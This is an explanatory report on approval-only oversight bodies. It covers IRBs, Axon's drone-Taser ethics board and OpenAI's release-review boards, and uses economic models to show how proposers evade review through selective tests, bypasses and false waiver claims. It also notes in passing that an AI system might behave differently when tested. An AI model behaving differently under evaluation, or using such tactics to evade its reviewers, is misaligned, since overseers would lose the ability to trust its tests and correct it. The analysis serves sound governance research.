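# Can oversight bodies that only approve or refuse constrain AI developers and military users of AI?

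## What an approval-only body is and how to tell whether it works

An approval-only body is a committee, court or office that can approve or refuse a proposal but cannot appoint, remove or direct the people who make it. The most familiar kind is in medicine. In the United States, a clinical trial of an experimental drug or device may not begin until an institutional review board (IRB), a panel of doctors, scientists and lay members, has approved the plan. The board can approve the plan, send it back for changes or refuse it, but it does not choose the researchers or decide which diseases they study.

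Similar arrangements now apply to some decisions about artificial intelligence. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee can hold back the release of a new model. In the US Department of Defense, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. People disagree about how much such bodies constrain developers and armed forces. A developer or an armed force usually knows its own systems better than any reviewer does, and it decides what to build and when to ask for approval. But a legally binding refusal can stop a project that its owners badly want, even if the reviewers have no other power.

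### Four powers

A body that supervises others can hold up to four powers over them. The first is a right to be informed, which is most useful as an information right, an enforceable claim to see documents, data, systems or staff without the proposer's permission. The second is an approval right, which means that an action may not lawfully or contractually go ahead without the body's consent. The third is the power to direct, which means ordering people to do something they had not proposed. The fourth is the appointment power, the power to choose or dismiss the decision-makers. An ordinary company's board of directors has all four over its chief executive. An approval-only body has the approval right and usually some access to information, but it cannot direct or appoint.

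Writers on management draw a related distinction between control and oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) adopt an older definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and contrast it with oversight, which means watching what others do. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only when combined with some control. For example, finding a dangerous fault in a model before release prevents no harm unless somebody can then hold the model back. On this definition, an approval right is a partial form of control, because its holder can constrain and sometimes terminate action but cannot initiate it.

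An IRB may require changes before it approves a study, which is a mild form of direction. But the researchers can always drop the study instead of complying, and the board cannot make them run a different one. This report therefore still counts bodies that attach conditions as approval-only.

### An advisory body: Axon's ethics board

An advisory body is one whose advice others may ignore without breaking any rule. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun and police body cameras, had an advisory AI ethics board of twelve academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In 2021 the company told the board that it planned a Taser that a drone could carry. Nine former members published a detailed account of what followed, *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023).

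The board spent more than a year on the idea. It considered only the use it found most persuasive, in which police would fly the drone at an armed person they might otherwise shoot. It designed a pilot study for that use with many safeguards, including a lock that would keep the weapon from firing until a supervisor confirmed that the shot was within policy. It then voted eight to four that Axon should not run the pilot, even if the company adopted every safeguard.

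Less than three weeks later, on June 2, 2022, Axon (2022) announced that it had formally begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings like the recent ones in Buffalo and Uvalde. The drones would sit ready in schools and other public places, a use that the board had never evaluated. Axon disclosed in the press release that most of the board had advised against police use of such drones, and asked the board to reconsider. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, said he had begged chief executive Rick Smith not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles required. Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory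 only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. Axon paused the project, and the board disbanded.

Smith described the same week differently. He said he had meant the announcement to start a conversation, according to AP's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022). In remarks carried by UAS Vision, he regretted that members had left before the company could answer their technical questions.

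The vote was not binding. The duty to consult existed on paper, but the members could not enforce it. Their public resignation did have an effect, but it did not last, and a member can resign only once. By 2023 The Markup found that Axon was still exploring the idea and had recently bought a Belgian drone maker, and that the old board's reports were no longer on its website. A new council, led by an Axon executive vice president, advised on "a limited number of products per year". In Axon's press release *Connected for Safety* (November 2026), the council's role is still to provide input and feedback.

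Advice can still be useful when a company is willing to listen, as Axon sometimes was. The members who resigned credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data.

An approval right would have ended the pilot. Whether it would have stopped the school drones depends on how the right is written, specifically whether a new use for a refused device counts as a new proposal and whether the company needs consent to begin development or only to sell.

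### Six questions

The value of an approval right depends on details like these. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that wants such a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. The six questions below overlap with much of that list, but they are for judging a body that already exists, so they focus more on how people get around it.

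1. What must proposers submit, and what event triggers the submission? (Coverage.)
2. What does the body see, and from whom? (Information.)
3. What happens without approval: does the action wait, or does it go ahead? (Default.)
4. How much time and staff does the body have?
5. Who can waive, override or bypass it, and who finds out?
6. Who chooses the members, who pays them, and who can dismiss them?

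IRBs are a good first case to examine because federal investigators once tested them with a fake study. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* how a team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a surgical gel, a company to make it and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The team sent its plan for human trials to three commercial IRBs, and one of them, Coast IRB, approved it by seven votes to none.

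The default was very strong, since no such trial may lawfully start without an IRB's consent. Coast failed on information. The applicants wrote that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the gel, and nobody at Coast searched the FDA's public database, which held no such clearance. The chair of Coast's board voted for the plan without reading all of it, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012). The board also had little time, because Coast's practice was to vote within 48 hours of receiving a proposal.

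Applicants paid Coast for its reviews, and the firm took in $9.3 million in a year. It sent out coupons for a free first review, with the slogan "coast through your next study". Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, answered that the reviewers were independent contractors who knew nothing of the firm's income. Even if that is true, applicants can still choose which firm reviews them, so a firm that often refuses will lose customers.

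Federal rules also did not cover every trial. The investigators set up a sham IRB with a dog as its president, and a real company sent it a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The sham board could have approved the proposal without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and used no FDA-regulated product.

The fifth question requires distinguishing waivers, overrides and bypasses. A waiver is an authorized decision to skip a required review. An override is an authorized decision to go ahead despite a refusal. A bypass is going ahead without either the required review or a waiver. Trying another IRB after a refusal was none of these, but it was allowed. In 2006 the government dropped a plan to make applicants disclose earlier refusals, so the second board might never have learned of the first refusal. However, Joanne Less, an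 FDA official, pointed out at the hearing that a device as risky as the invented gel also needed the FDA's own approval, so Coast's vote alone could not lawfully have started the trial.

### Why a low refusal rate proves little

People judging whether an approval body works tend to ask first how often it refuses. At the same hearing, Representative Edward Markey read out Coast's figures, which showed that it had approved all 356 proposals it received in five years, with one dissent in 2,492 individual votes. Dueber disputed the count, saying that Coast had reviewed more studies and that its later audits had overturned some approvals. Critics have made a similar complaint about the secret US court that authorises intelligence surveillance, which approves nearly every request.

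The undercover test justified the suspicion about Coast. The rate alone would not have, because it is compatible with very different facts. Suppose a body receives 100 proposals in a year and refuses 2. That could happen in three different situations.

| | Good proposals | Lax body | Deterred proposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans drafted | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Unsafe as drafted | 2 | 22 | 42 |
| Dropped before submission | 0 | 0 | 20 |
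| Repaired before submission | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Submitted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsafe but approved | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Let *u* be the share of submitted proposals that are unsafe and *d* the share of those that the body catches. If the body never refuses a sound proposal, its refusal rate is *u* × *d*. This rate is 0.02 both with good proposals (0.02 × 1) and with a lax body (0.22 × 1/11), so an outsider who sees only the rate cannot work out *u* and *d*. When proposers are deterred from submitting unsafe proposals, *u* and *d* are the same as with good proposals. An outsider could not distinguish these two cases even with a perfect record of the body's decisions, because the difference arose before anyone submitted a proposal.

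If the body were abolished, 2 more unsafe plans would go ahead in the case where proposals are good. Abolishing the lax body would also let through only 2 more, on top of the 20 it already approves. Where proposers are deterred, the number could be as high as 42, provided that they dropped or repaired their plans because of the review and not from conscience or fear of a lawsuit. A body with much influence and a body with almost none can therefore report the same refusal rate. A high rate is no better as a guide, since it may only mean that applicants are careless or that reviewers turn down sound work.

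The most useful way to tell the three apart is to look at changes to proposals, if the record shows what changed. Coast asked the GAO's team for minor edits. The team gave up on the other two boards because they asked searching questions about animal tests that had never happened and about how the surgeon would record incisions. Kutz reports a vote to reject at only one of those two boards. A count of refusals could have missed a board that stopped the trial just as effectively by asking for something the applicants did not have.

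Withdrawn proposals also suggest deterrence, but organisations drop many weak plans internally, where outsiders cannot count them. Finding those plans takes drafts, internal emails or interviews, which usually requires a right to information. Delay is harder to interpret, because a proposal that takes three months may have been scrutinised closely or may have waited for the one person available to review it. Very fast approval of complicated proposals is better evidence than delay, and suggests that the body is not working well.

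All three worlds assume that proposers submit everything they should. If they withhold their worst plans, the body sees only the acceptable ones and may decide every one of those correctly. Something close to this happened at Axon, where a tally of the ethics board's votes would include the police pilot but miss the school drones. To find bypasses, evaluators have to look outside the body's own files and compare what it reviewed with what the organisation built, released or used.

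Later incidents are the most direct sign of a lax body, but they are slow to appear and depend heavily on chance. If each of the 20 unsafe approvals independently has a 5% chance of causing a visible accident within a year, the expected number of accidents is one. But the chance of seeing none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so a year without accidents is weak evidence that the body is strict enough.

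Planting a bad proposal, as the GAO did, avoids most of these problems, because the tester knows that the proposal is unsafe and can measure *d* directly. The GAO tested only three boards, though, and they were not representative, because the team picked them for paperwork that looked light. No one has found a good routine substitute. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the United States had about 2,300 IRBs. Each year the FDA inspected an average of 133, and the other responsible office aimed for three or four routine inspections. The inspectors checked whether boards followed the regulations. Nearly fifty years after Congress had made such boards a condition of federal research money, neither agency had assessed how well the reviews protect the people in the trials, partly because no validated measure existed.

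## Why the power to refuse can be strong or empty: three models from economics

It is hard to measure what approval bodies achieve, so this section considers what they could achieve in principle. It uses three models from economics in which one side makes proposals and the other can only accept or refuse them. The models imply that the same right to refuse can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what happens after a refusal, who produces the evidence and how much the reviewer knows. None of the models is about AI, so the figures for AI systems below are only illustrations.

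### What happens after a refusal

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled an official who wants the largest possible budget. Residents cannot amend the proposal, so they will vote for any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, which is the budget that applies if the vote fails. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority still likes as much as the fallback. The worse the fallback is for residents, the more the official can ask for. In Oregon the fallback depended on what a district had spent in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a zero fallback would spend more than otherwise similar ones, but they had not yet tested this.

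Now suppose a number from 0 to 10 measures how strong the safeguards on a new AI system are. The developer wants level 2 and the reviewer wants level 8, and each is less satisfied the further the level is from its ideal. The developer makes a single offer.

Suppose a refusal means no release, and the reviewer considers no release exactly as good as a release at level 5. The reviewer will then accept level 5 or higher, so the developer offers 5, provided it would rather release at 5 than not at all. The approval right has raised the safeguards by three levels. Now suppose the release goes ahead at level 2 even after a refusal. The reviewer then has no reason to turn down an offer of 2, so the developer offers 2 and the review changes nothing. Axon's ethics board was in roughly this position.

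More generally, if the reviewer ranks the default equal to a release at level *r*, and *r* is no higher than 8, the developer offers *r* or 2, whichever is higher. The offer does not depend on how much the developer wants the release. Even a developer that would go bankrupt without it offers only 5 in the first case, because the reviewer cannot make a counteroffer. If the reviewer could make the single offer instead, it would ask for 8, and a desperate developer would agree. Bodies that can attach conditions to an approval, as IRBs do, have some of this power.

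A harsher default can also make the reviewer weaker. Suppose the new system repairs dangerous faults in an older one that the public still uses, so the reviewer considers blocking the release no better than accepting safeguards at level 3. The developer then has to offer only 3. If refusal instead kept a sound older version with level 6 safeguards in service, the developer would have to offer 6. Romer and Rosenthal made the same argument about zero-base budgeting, a 1970s plan to make Congress review federal programmes from a budget of zero every five years. They expected it to strengthen agencies whose programmes Congress wanted to keep, because a zero budget would be too painful to carry out. By the same logic, reviewers will have the least power over the systems whose cancellation would do the most damage, such as a weapon that an army needs during a war.

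Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, a proposer who knows what the voters want, and a fallback fixed by law. A developer may be able to change the fallback, for example by promising a system to hospitals before the review so that a refusal would hurt patients. It can usually also submit another proposal after a refusal. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) covers a sequence of votes, and *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) covers a proposer who can keep trying indefinitely but doesn't know the reviewer's preferences.

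In a version of their example, an older system with safeguards at level 10 stays in service until the two sides agree, and the developer still wants 2. A strict reviewer, whose ideal is 7, would accept 4 or higher. A lenient reviewer, whose ideal is 5, would accept even 2. If the developer knew it faced the lenient reviewer, it would offer 2 and get it. But a patient lenient reviewer that keeps its preferences secret can refuse 2 and wait for the developer to raise its offer to 4, the least a strict reviewer would accept.

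The developer can get around this by opening with an offer slightly above 8. A strict reviewer accepts, while a lenient one refuses because it finds so many safeguards excessive. The refusal reveals that the reviewer is lenient, and the developer offers 2 from then on. This is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of a lenient reviewer is more than two in three. Both patterns of behaviour can be stable, so Ali and colleagues conclude that norms about who gives way matter a great deal. However, the tactic works only on a reviewer who would refuse a proposal for being too safe. If the reviewer always prefers more safeguards, secrecy and patience favour the reviewer.

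### Who designs the test

Even with a strong default, a reviewer has to tell good proposals from bad ones, often with evidence that the proposer chose. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor wins the most convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

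Suppose that 72 of every 100 AI systems are safe and that the reviewer approves a system only when at least 90% sure it is safe. This threshold is equivalent to scoring a safe approval as +1, an unsafe approval as −9 and a refusal as 0, because at 90% confidence the expected gain equals the expected loss. Without a test, the reviewer is 72% sure of each system and refuses them all, for a score of 0. With a fully informative test, it would approve the 72 safe systems and refuse the 28 unsafe ones, for a score of 72.

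A developer that designs the test and wants as many approvals as possible would reason as follows.

1. Every safe system should pass. Failing one would lose an approval and make the remaining passes less convincing.
2. The reviewer will trust a pass as long as at least nine-tenths of the systems that pass are safe. Since 72 is nine-tenths of 80, the test can pass 80 systems in all.
3. The test should therefore pass 8 of the 28 unsafe systems, or two in seven, and fail the other 20. The developer might achieve this by testing for some dangerous abilities and leaving out others.

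The reviewer approves 80 systems, 8 of them unsafe. Its score is 72 − (9 × 8) = 0, the same as if it had refused everything. No other test could get more approvals from this reviewer, because it needs 90% confidence to approve and the 80 approved systems already include all 72 safe ones.

| | Approved | Unsafe but approved | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, everything refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
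| Fully informative test | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Developer's test, reviewer requires 90% | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Developer's test, reviewer requires 96% | 75 | 3 | 45 |

All 20 refusals under the developer's test are correct, so an outsider who audited only the refusals would think the reviewer was doing an excellent job.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer commits to a test beforehand and reports the result whatever it is. They give medical research as a realistic case, since leading journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Registration makes it harder to hide bad results, but it does not by itself stop the sponsor from designing the trial, and in this model all the harm comes from the design.

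Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, prove that under fairly general conditions a developer that tests in secret can do as well as one that tests in public, even if the reviewer is suspicious. In their example, half of all products are good, and a buyer needs to be 75% sure that a product is good before adopting it. With a single public test, the seller can get two-thirds of products adopted by passing all the good ones and a third of the bad. With secret tests, the seller repeats a test as often as possible and shows only the best result. The buyer expects this and discounts each pass, so the seller has to use a stricter test. If the seller can run two tests on average, each may pass only a fifth of bad products, but a third still get through overall, the same share as with the public test. A buyer who took every pass at face value would do worse, since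 the seller could repeat the original, weaker test and get half of the bad products through.

Real reviewers may not be as careful as the ideal ones in these models. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment on a related model, participants played researchers who could select their samples to win approval from an evaluator. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for applying economic models of testing to AI, but cautions that AI evaluations may differ meaningfully from other kinds. Unlike a drug, an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested.

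The reviewer can do better by committing to a stricter standard. If it promises to refuse anything below 96% confidence, the developer's best test passes 75 systems, 3 of them unsafe, and the reviewer's score rises from 0 to 45. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a reviewer who could commit to refusing whenever any doubt remained would force full disclosure. The promise is hard to keep because once a system reaches 93% confidence, the reviewer would rather approve it, and a developer that expects this will design its test accordingly. A published standard, or a reputation for sticking to one, makes the promise more credible.

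A developer that knows in advance about a weak check by the reviewer can offset it. If the reviewer catches a quarter of the unsafe systems that pass the developer's test, it stops 2 of the 8 and its score rises to 18. But a developer that expects this can loosen its own test until 8 unsafe systems again pass both. To gain anything, the reviewer needs either a check whose contents the developer cannot predict or one that catches more than 20 of the 28 unsafe systems by itself.

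Repeated dealings can help either side. In the example, refusing everything deprives the developer of 80 approvals and leaves the reviewer no worse off, so a reviewer who will see the same developer again can hold out for a better test. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes this kind of temporary refusal as a way to push the other side towards honesty. But according to *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), a sender who could lie can partly recover the power to commit by dealing with many receivers over time. A developer could therefore earn a reputation for reporting its results truthfully while still choosing tests that suit it.

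It also matters whether the consequences of a decision become public. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), the sender's best test for a single round may not be the best over many rounds. It depends on whether the sender's preferred action reveals the truth. If it does, full disclosure can serve the sender better. Approval usually reveals more than refusal, because people use the approved system and may discover its faults. Developers that expect to seek approval again therefore have some reason to test honestly, but this incentive is weak if failures are rare or stay secret.

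### When evidence arrives over time and costs money

Kamenica and Gentzkow's test is free and happens all at once. In *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), a company pays for research as it goes along. Everyone sees the results as they come in, and the company can apply for approval, continue or give up. The outcome depends on what the reviewer is entitled to do, and the paper compares three arrangements that roughly match the history of American drug regulation.

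From 1905 a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research. Under such rules, a company applies once, as soon as its evidence is just good enough. If research costs almost nothing and delay does the company almost no harm, the result approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's, even though the company has not committed itself to any test. In the AI example, the oversight body again approves 80 systems, 8 of them unsafe.

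In 1938, after about 106 people had died from a medicine that contained a toxic solvent, Congress set up a formal approval process, and the FDA gradually gained the power to demand further evidence. A reviewer with this power asks for more than the bare minimum because the company pays for the research. Companies respond by giving up sooner on doubtful products. After thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe and Canada, amendments in 1962 created the third arrangement by allowing the FDA to set standards before the research began. Henry and Ottaviani show that the best standard to announce is somewhat lower than the one the reviewer would otherwise insist on, because it keeps companies from giving up too early. Companies and reviewer are both better off than when the reviewer keeps asking for more.

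A higher standard can reduce the number of unsafe systems approved but cause developers to abandon more safe ones. Suppose a developer facing a 90% standard gives up once confidence in its system falls to 30%. Average confidence must remain at 72%, so 70 of 100 systems reach approval and 30 do not (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72). Seven of the approved systems are unsafe, and 9 of the abandoned ones are safe. Now suppose the standard is 96% and the developer, facing longer and costlier research, gives up at 48%. Only 50 systems reach approval, 2 of them unsafe, and the developer abandons 24 safe ones. The reviewer's score rises from 0 to 30, but society loses 15 more safe systems.

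Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when research or delay is expensive enough, the weakest reviewer produces the best combined result for the two sides. In the example, leaving aside the cost of research, this is true if each approval is worth more than 1.5 to the developer, on a scale where a safe approval is worth 1 to the reviewer. This is a serious argument against very demanding review, but it covers only the gains and losses of the developer and the reviewer. If an unsafe AI system would mostly harm outsiders, the conclusion holds only if the reviewer's score includes that harm in full.

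Approval can also be ongoing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a regulator who keeps monitoring a provider and adjusts the size of the provider's licence, up to a cap, as favourable evidence accumulates.

### When the reviewer follows the proposer

The reviewers in the models so far have had unlimited time to think. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) consider a boss with limited time. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and show how a boss can keep all of her formal authority while losing most of her real authority.

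In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects and do not fully agree about which is best. At first neither knows what any of the projects would bring. Both can investigate, at a cost, and the boss learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss learns the facts, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his favourite is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to her on average. Before the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

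*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the boss's effort to investigate and *e* is the subordinate's. The boss investigates less when the subordinate is well informed or shares her aims, and the subordinate investigates more when the boss is less likely to overrule him.

In a numerical example of overload, *α* is one half and each side's favourite project is worth 1 to it. Effort reduces the boss's payoff by 0.75 times the square of her total effort, and the subordinate's by half the square of his. With one subordinate, each side learns the facts half the time, and the subordinate gets his way in 25% of cases. If the boss has a second, identical subordinate, her chance of learning the facts about each one's projects falls to 20%, while each subordinate's chance rises to 80%. Each subordinate then gets his way in 64% of cases, although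 the boss's formal powers are unchanged.

Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this, because subordinates who expect to get their way work harder at finding good projects. A safety reviewer has less reason to welcome it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring, in which everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing and more checking improves behaviour. Reviewing AI systems is partly monitoring, since some failures are obvious once somebody looks, and partly a matter of judgement, for which the reviewer needs the developer's own research.

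An approval-only body also differs from this boss because it cannot substitute a project of its own. If it knows nothing about a proposal, it has to decide from the proposer's record. Under the scores used earlier, an uninformed reviewer refuses everything if 72% of systems are safe, but approves everything if 95% are safe, for a score of 95 − (9 × 5) = 50. If it can investigate 20 of every 100 systems, it will on average find one of the five unsafe ones and approve the other four. A reviewer is therefore most tempted to rubber-stamp when the proposer is usually right, and doing so may be rational.

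Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed boss can sometimes partly make up for her ignorance by requiring proof that a project is not one of the harmful ones before she accepts it. This works only if she can verify the proof. She also cannot count on the subordinate to volunteer what he knows. When their aims are far apart, he does better by withholding information that would make her own investigation easier. This is one reason reviewers need enforceable information rights.

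Time pressure has much the same effect as overload. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of review uses up a larger share of its useful life, so the boss investigates briefly and then approves. A subordinate whose project the boss would dislike may submit it late on purpose, though the lateness could make the boss suspicious. Adding reviewers does not reliably help. Reviewers who all want the same thing may each leave the work to the others. If they want different things, one of them is more likely to veto, but the subordinate may also be able to play them off against each other.

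Over time, a boss can gain from a reputation for overruling her subordinates only on important matters, because they will then keep working hard on the rest. Such a boss rarely refuses anything, so her refusal rate, like an IRB's, is a poor guide to her real authority.

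## OpenAI's release reviews: the Deployment Safety Board and the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has had two bodies that review new models before release. The Deployment Safety Board is run jointly with Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, and terms agreed in October 2025 give it a contractual right of approval. Much of the evidence about both bodies comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and several current and former insiders testified.

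The economic models above assume that proposals reach the reviewer. At OpenAI, this step has often been the weak point. In the best-documented failures, people deployed or tried to deploy models without a review, or ran tests that may never have required one.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021, when no law or outside commitment required them. The companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which covers later use in other products. The review included finding out what the model could do. The companies applied the process to several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

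Microsoft ran the board jointly with OpenAI, but it also proposed releases because it wanted to put OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft called the process a review, while former insiders speak of the board's approval or clearance, so they evidently thought a release needed the board's consent. It is less clear whether going ahead without that consent would have broken a contract or only an understanding between the companies.

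The first known failure happened in 2022, when Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained a version of GPT-4, which was then unreleased, and Kokotajlo said he was told Microsoft had not obtained the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. According to Kokotajlo, it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. He said such safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

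Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft at first denied it, with its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Later accounts support Kokotajlo on the main point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, reported confirmation that someone at Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article based on an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says the same and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without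 users knowing, report claims*. Some of these accounts may rely on the same informants, so they are not four independent confirmations, but the test very probably happened roughly as Kokotajlo said.

On that reading, Microsoft bypassed the board, since it had neither the required review nor a waiver. The test also made the board's decision harder, because withholding approval would no longer keep the model from the public. The board would have had to interrupt a launch already under way at a partner company that had just ignored it. If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft went ahead over the objection of the other company behind the board.

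A second problem was that OpenAI's directors could not rely on the Deployment Safety Board's decisions while they learned of them from Altman, the executive whose products the board was reviewing. According to the article based on Hagey's book, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The joint board itself may have done its work properly here, since it seems to have withheld approval from the other two.

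### What Murati testified

The clearest evidence of an attempt to skip a review came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that, in a video deposition played at the trial in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. She said she then made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

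According to the Piedmont Exedra, Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, made a stronger claim while questioning an expert witness. He said that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If this was the same episode, Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts the claim that there was no review. The witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, had to assume that Molo's facts were true. He said that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

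Other witnesses described directors who did not know what was going on. Tasha McCauley, who sat on the nonprofit's board until November 2023, testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board had expressed extreme concern that ChatGPT was released "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness.

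Altman, however, told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money needed for safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself. OpenAI's lawyers presented the suit as an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's own AI business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati said that Altman sometimes deceived her, but she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board dismissed him in November 2023, because she feared the company would fall apart.

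The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does little to confirm or refute Murati's account, because the jurors were deciding Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose and its conversion into a business. They could find for the company whether or not Altman had misdescribed one legal opinion.

In the Indian test, the board was simply ignored. In the later case, as Murati tells it, Altman said that somebody with authority had already decided the review was unnecessary, which amounts to claiming a waiver that did not exist. An employee who believes such a claim will skip the review in good faith. Murati had the rank to question the chief executive and still see that the model went to the board, but an engineer with a launch date to meet would have found that much harder. Nobody would have needed to be brave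 if a waiver counted only when its author sent it to the board in writing before the release.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Internal policy set the committee's powers at the time. They became part of an agreement with public officials a year later, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. This kind of company has shareholders, but its directors must also pursue a stated public purpose.

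OpenAI began as a charity registered in Delaware, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, could have gone to court to stop the change. Instead they agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), set out the ones that concern safety:

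- The committee stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, and any further information they are given about safety and security.
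- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

The second commitment is unusually strong. Many safety rules bind a company only to its own standards, so it may release any model that meets them. Kolter's committee can refuse a model that meets OpenAI's standards, which guards against OpenAI setting its thresholds too low.

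The agreements also describe the committee as having a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but the contract is secret. Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, noted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the committee's powers must be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, and that a private document from September 2024 apparently describes that practice. Outsiders therefore do not know which actions need the committee's consent, or what happens if the committee does not respond. A power to halt releases is weaker than a rule that every release needs approval, because a committee that is busy or badly informed will halt very little. Kolter has spoken of a "final review" before release, which suggests that the company waits for the committee, at least for some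 models.

### A committee whose parent can dismiss the directors

The committee fits the definition of an approval-only body because it can hold back a model or insist on safeguards but does not choose the company's directors or chief executive. Only the nonprofit's full board can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the company's board in any twelve months. If the company ignored a refusal, the committee could in theory ask the rest of the nonprofit's board to replace the directors responsible.

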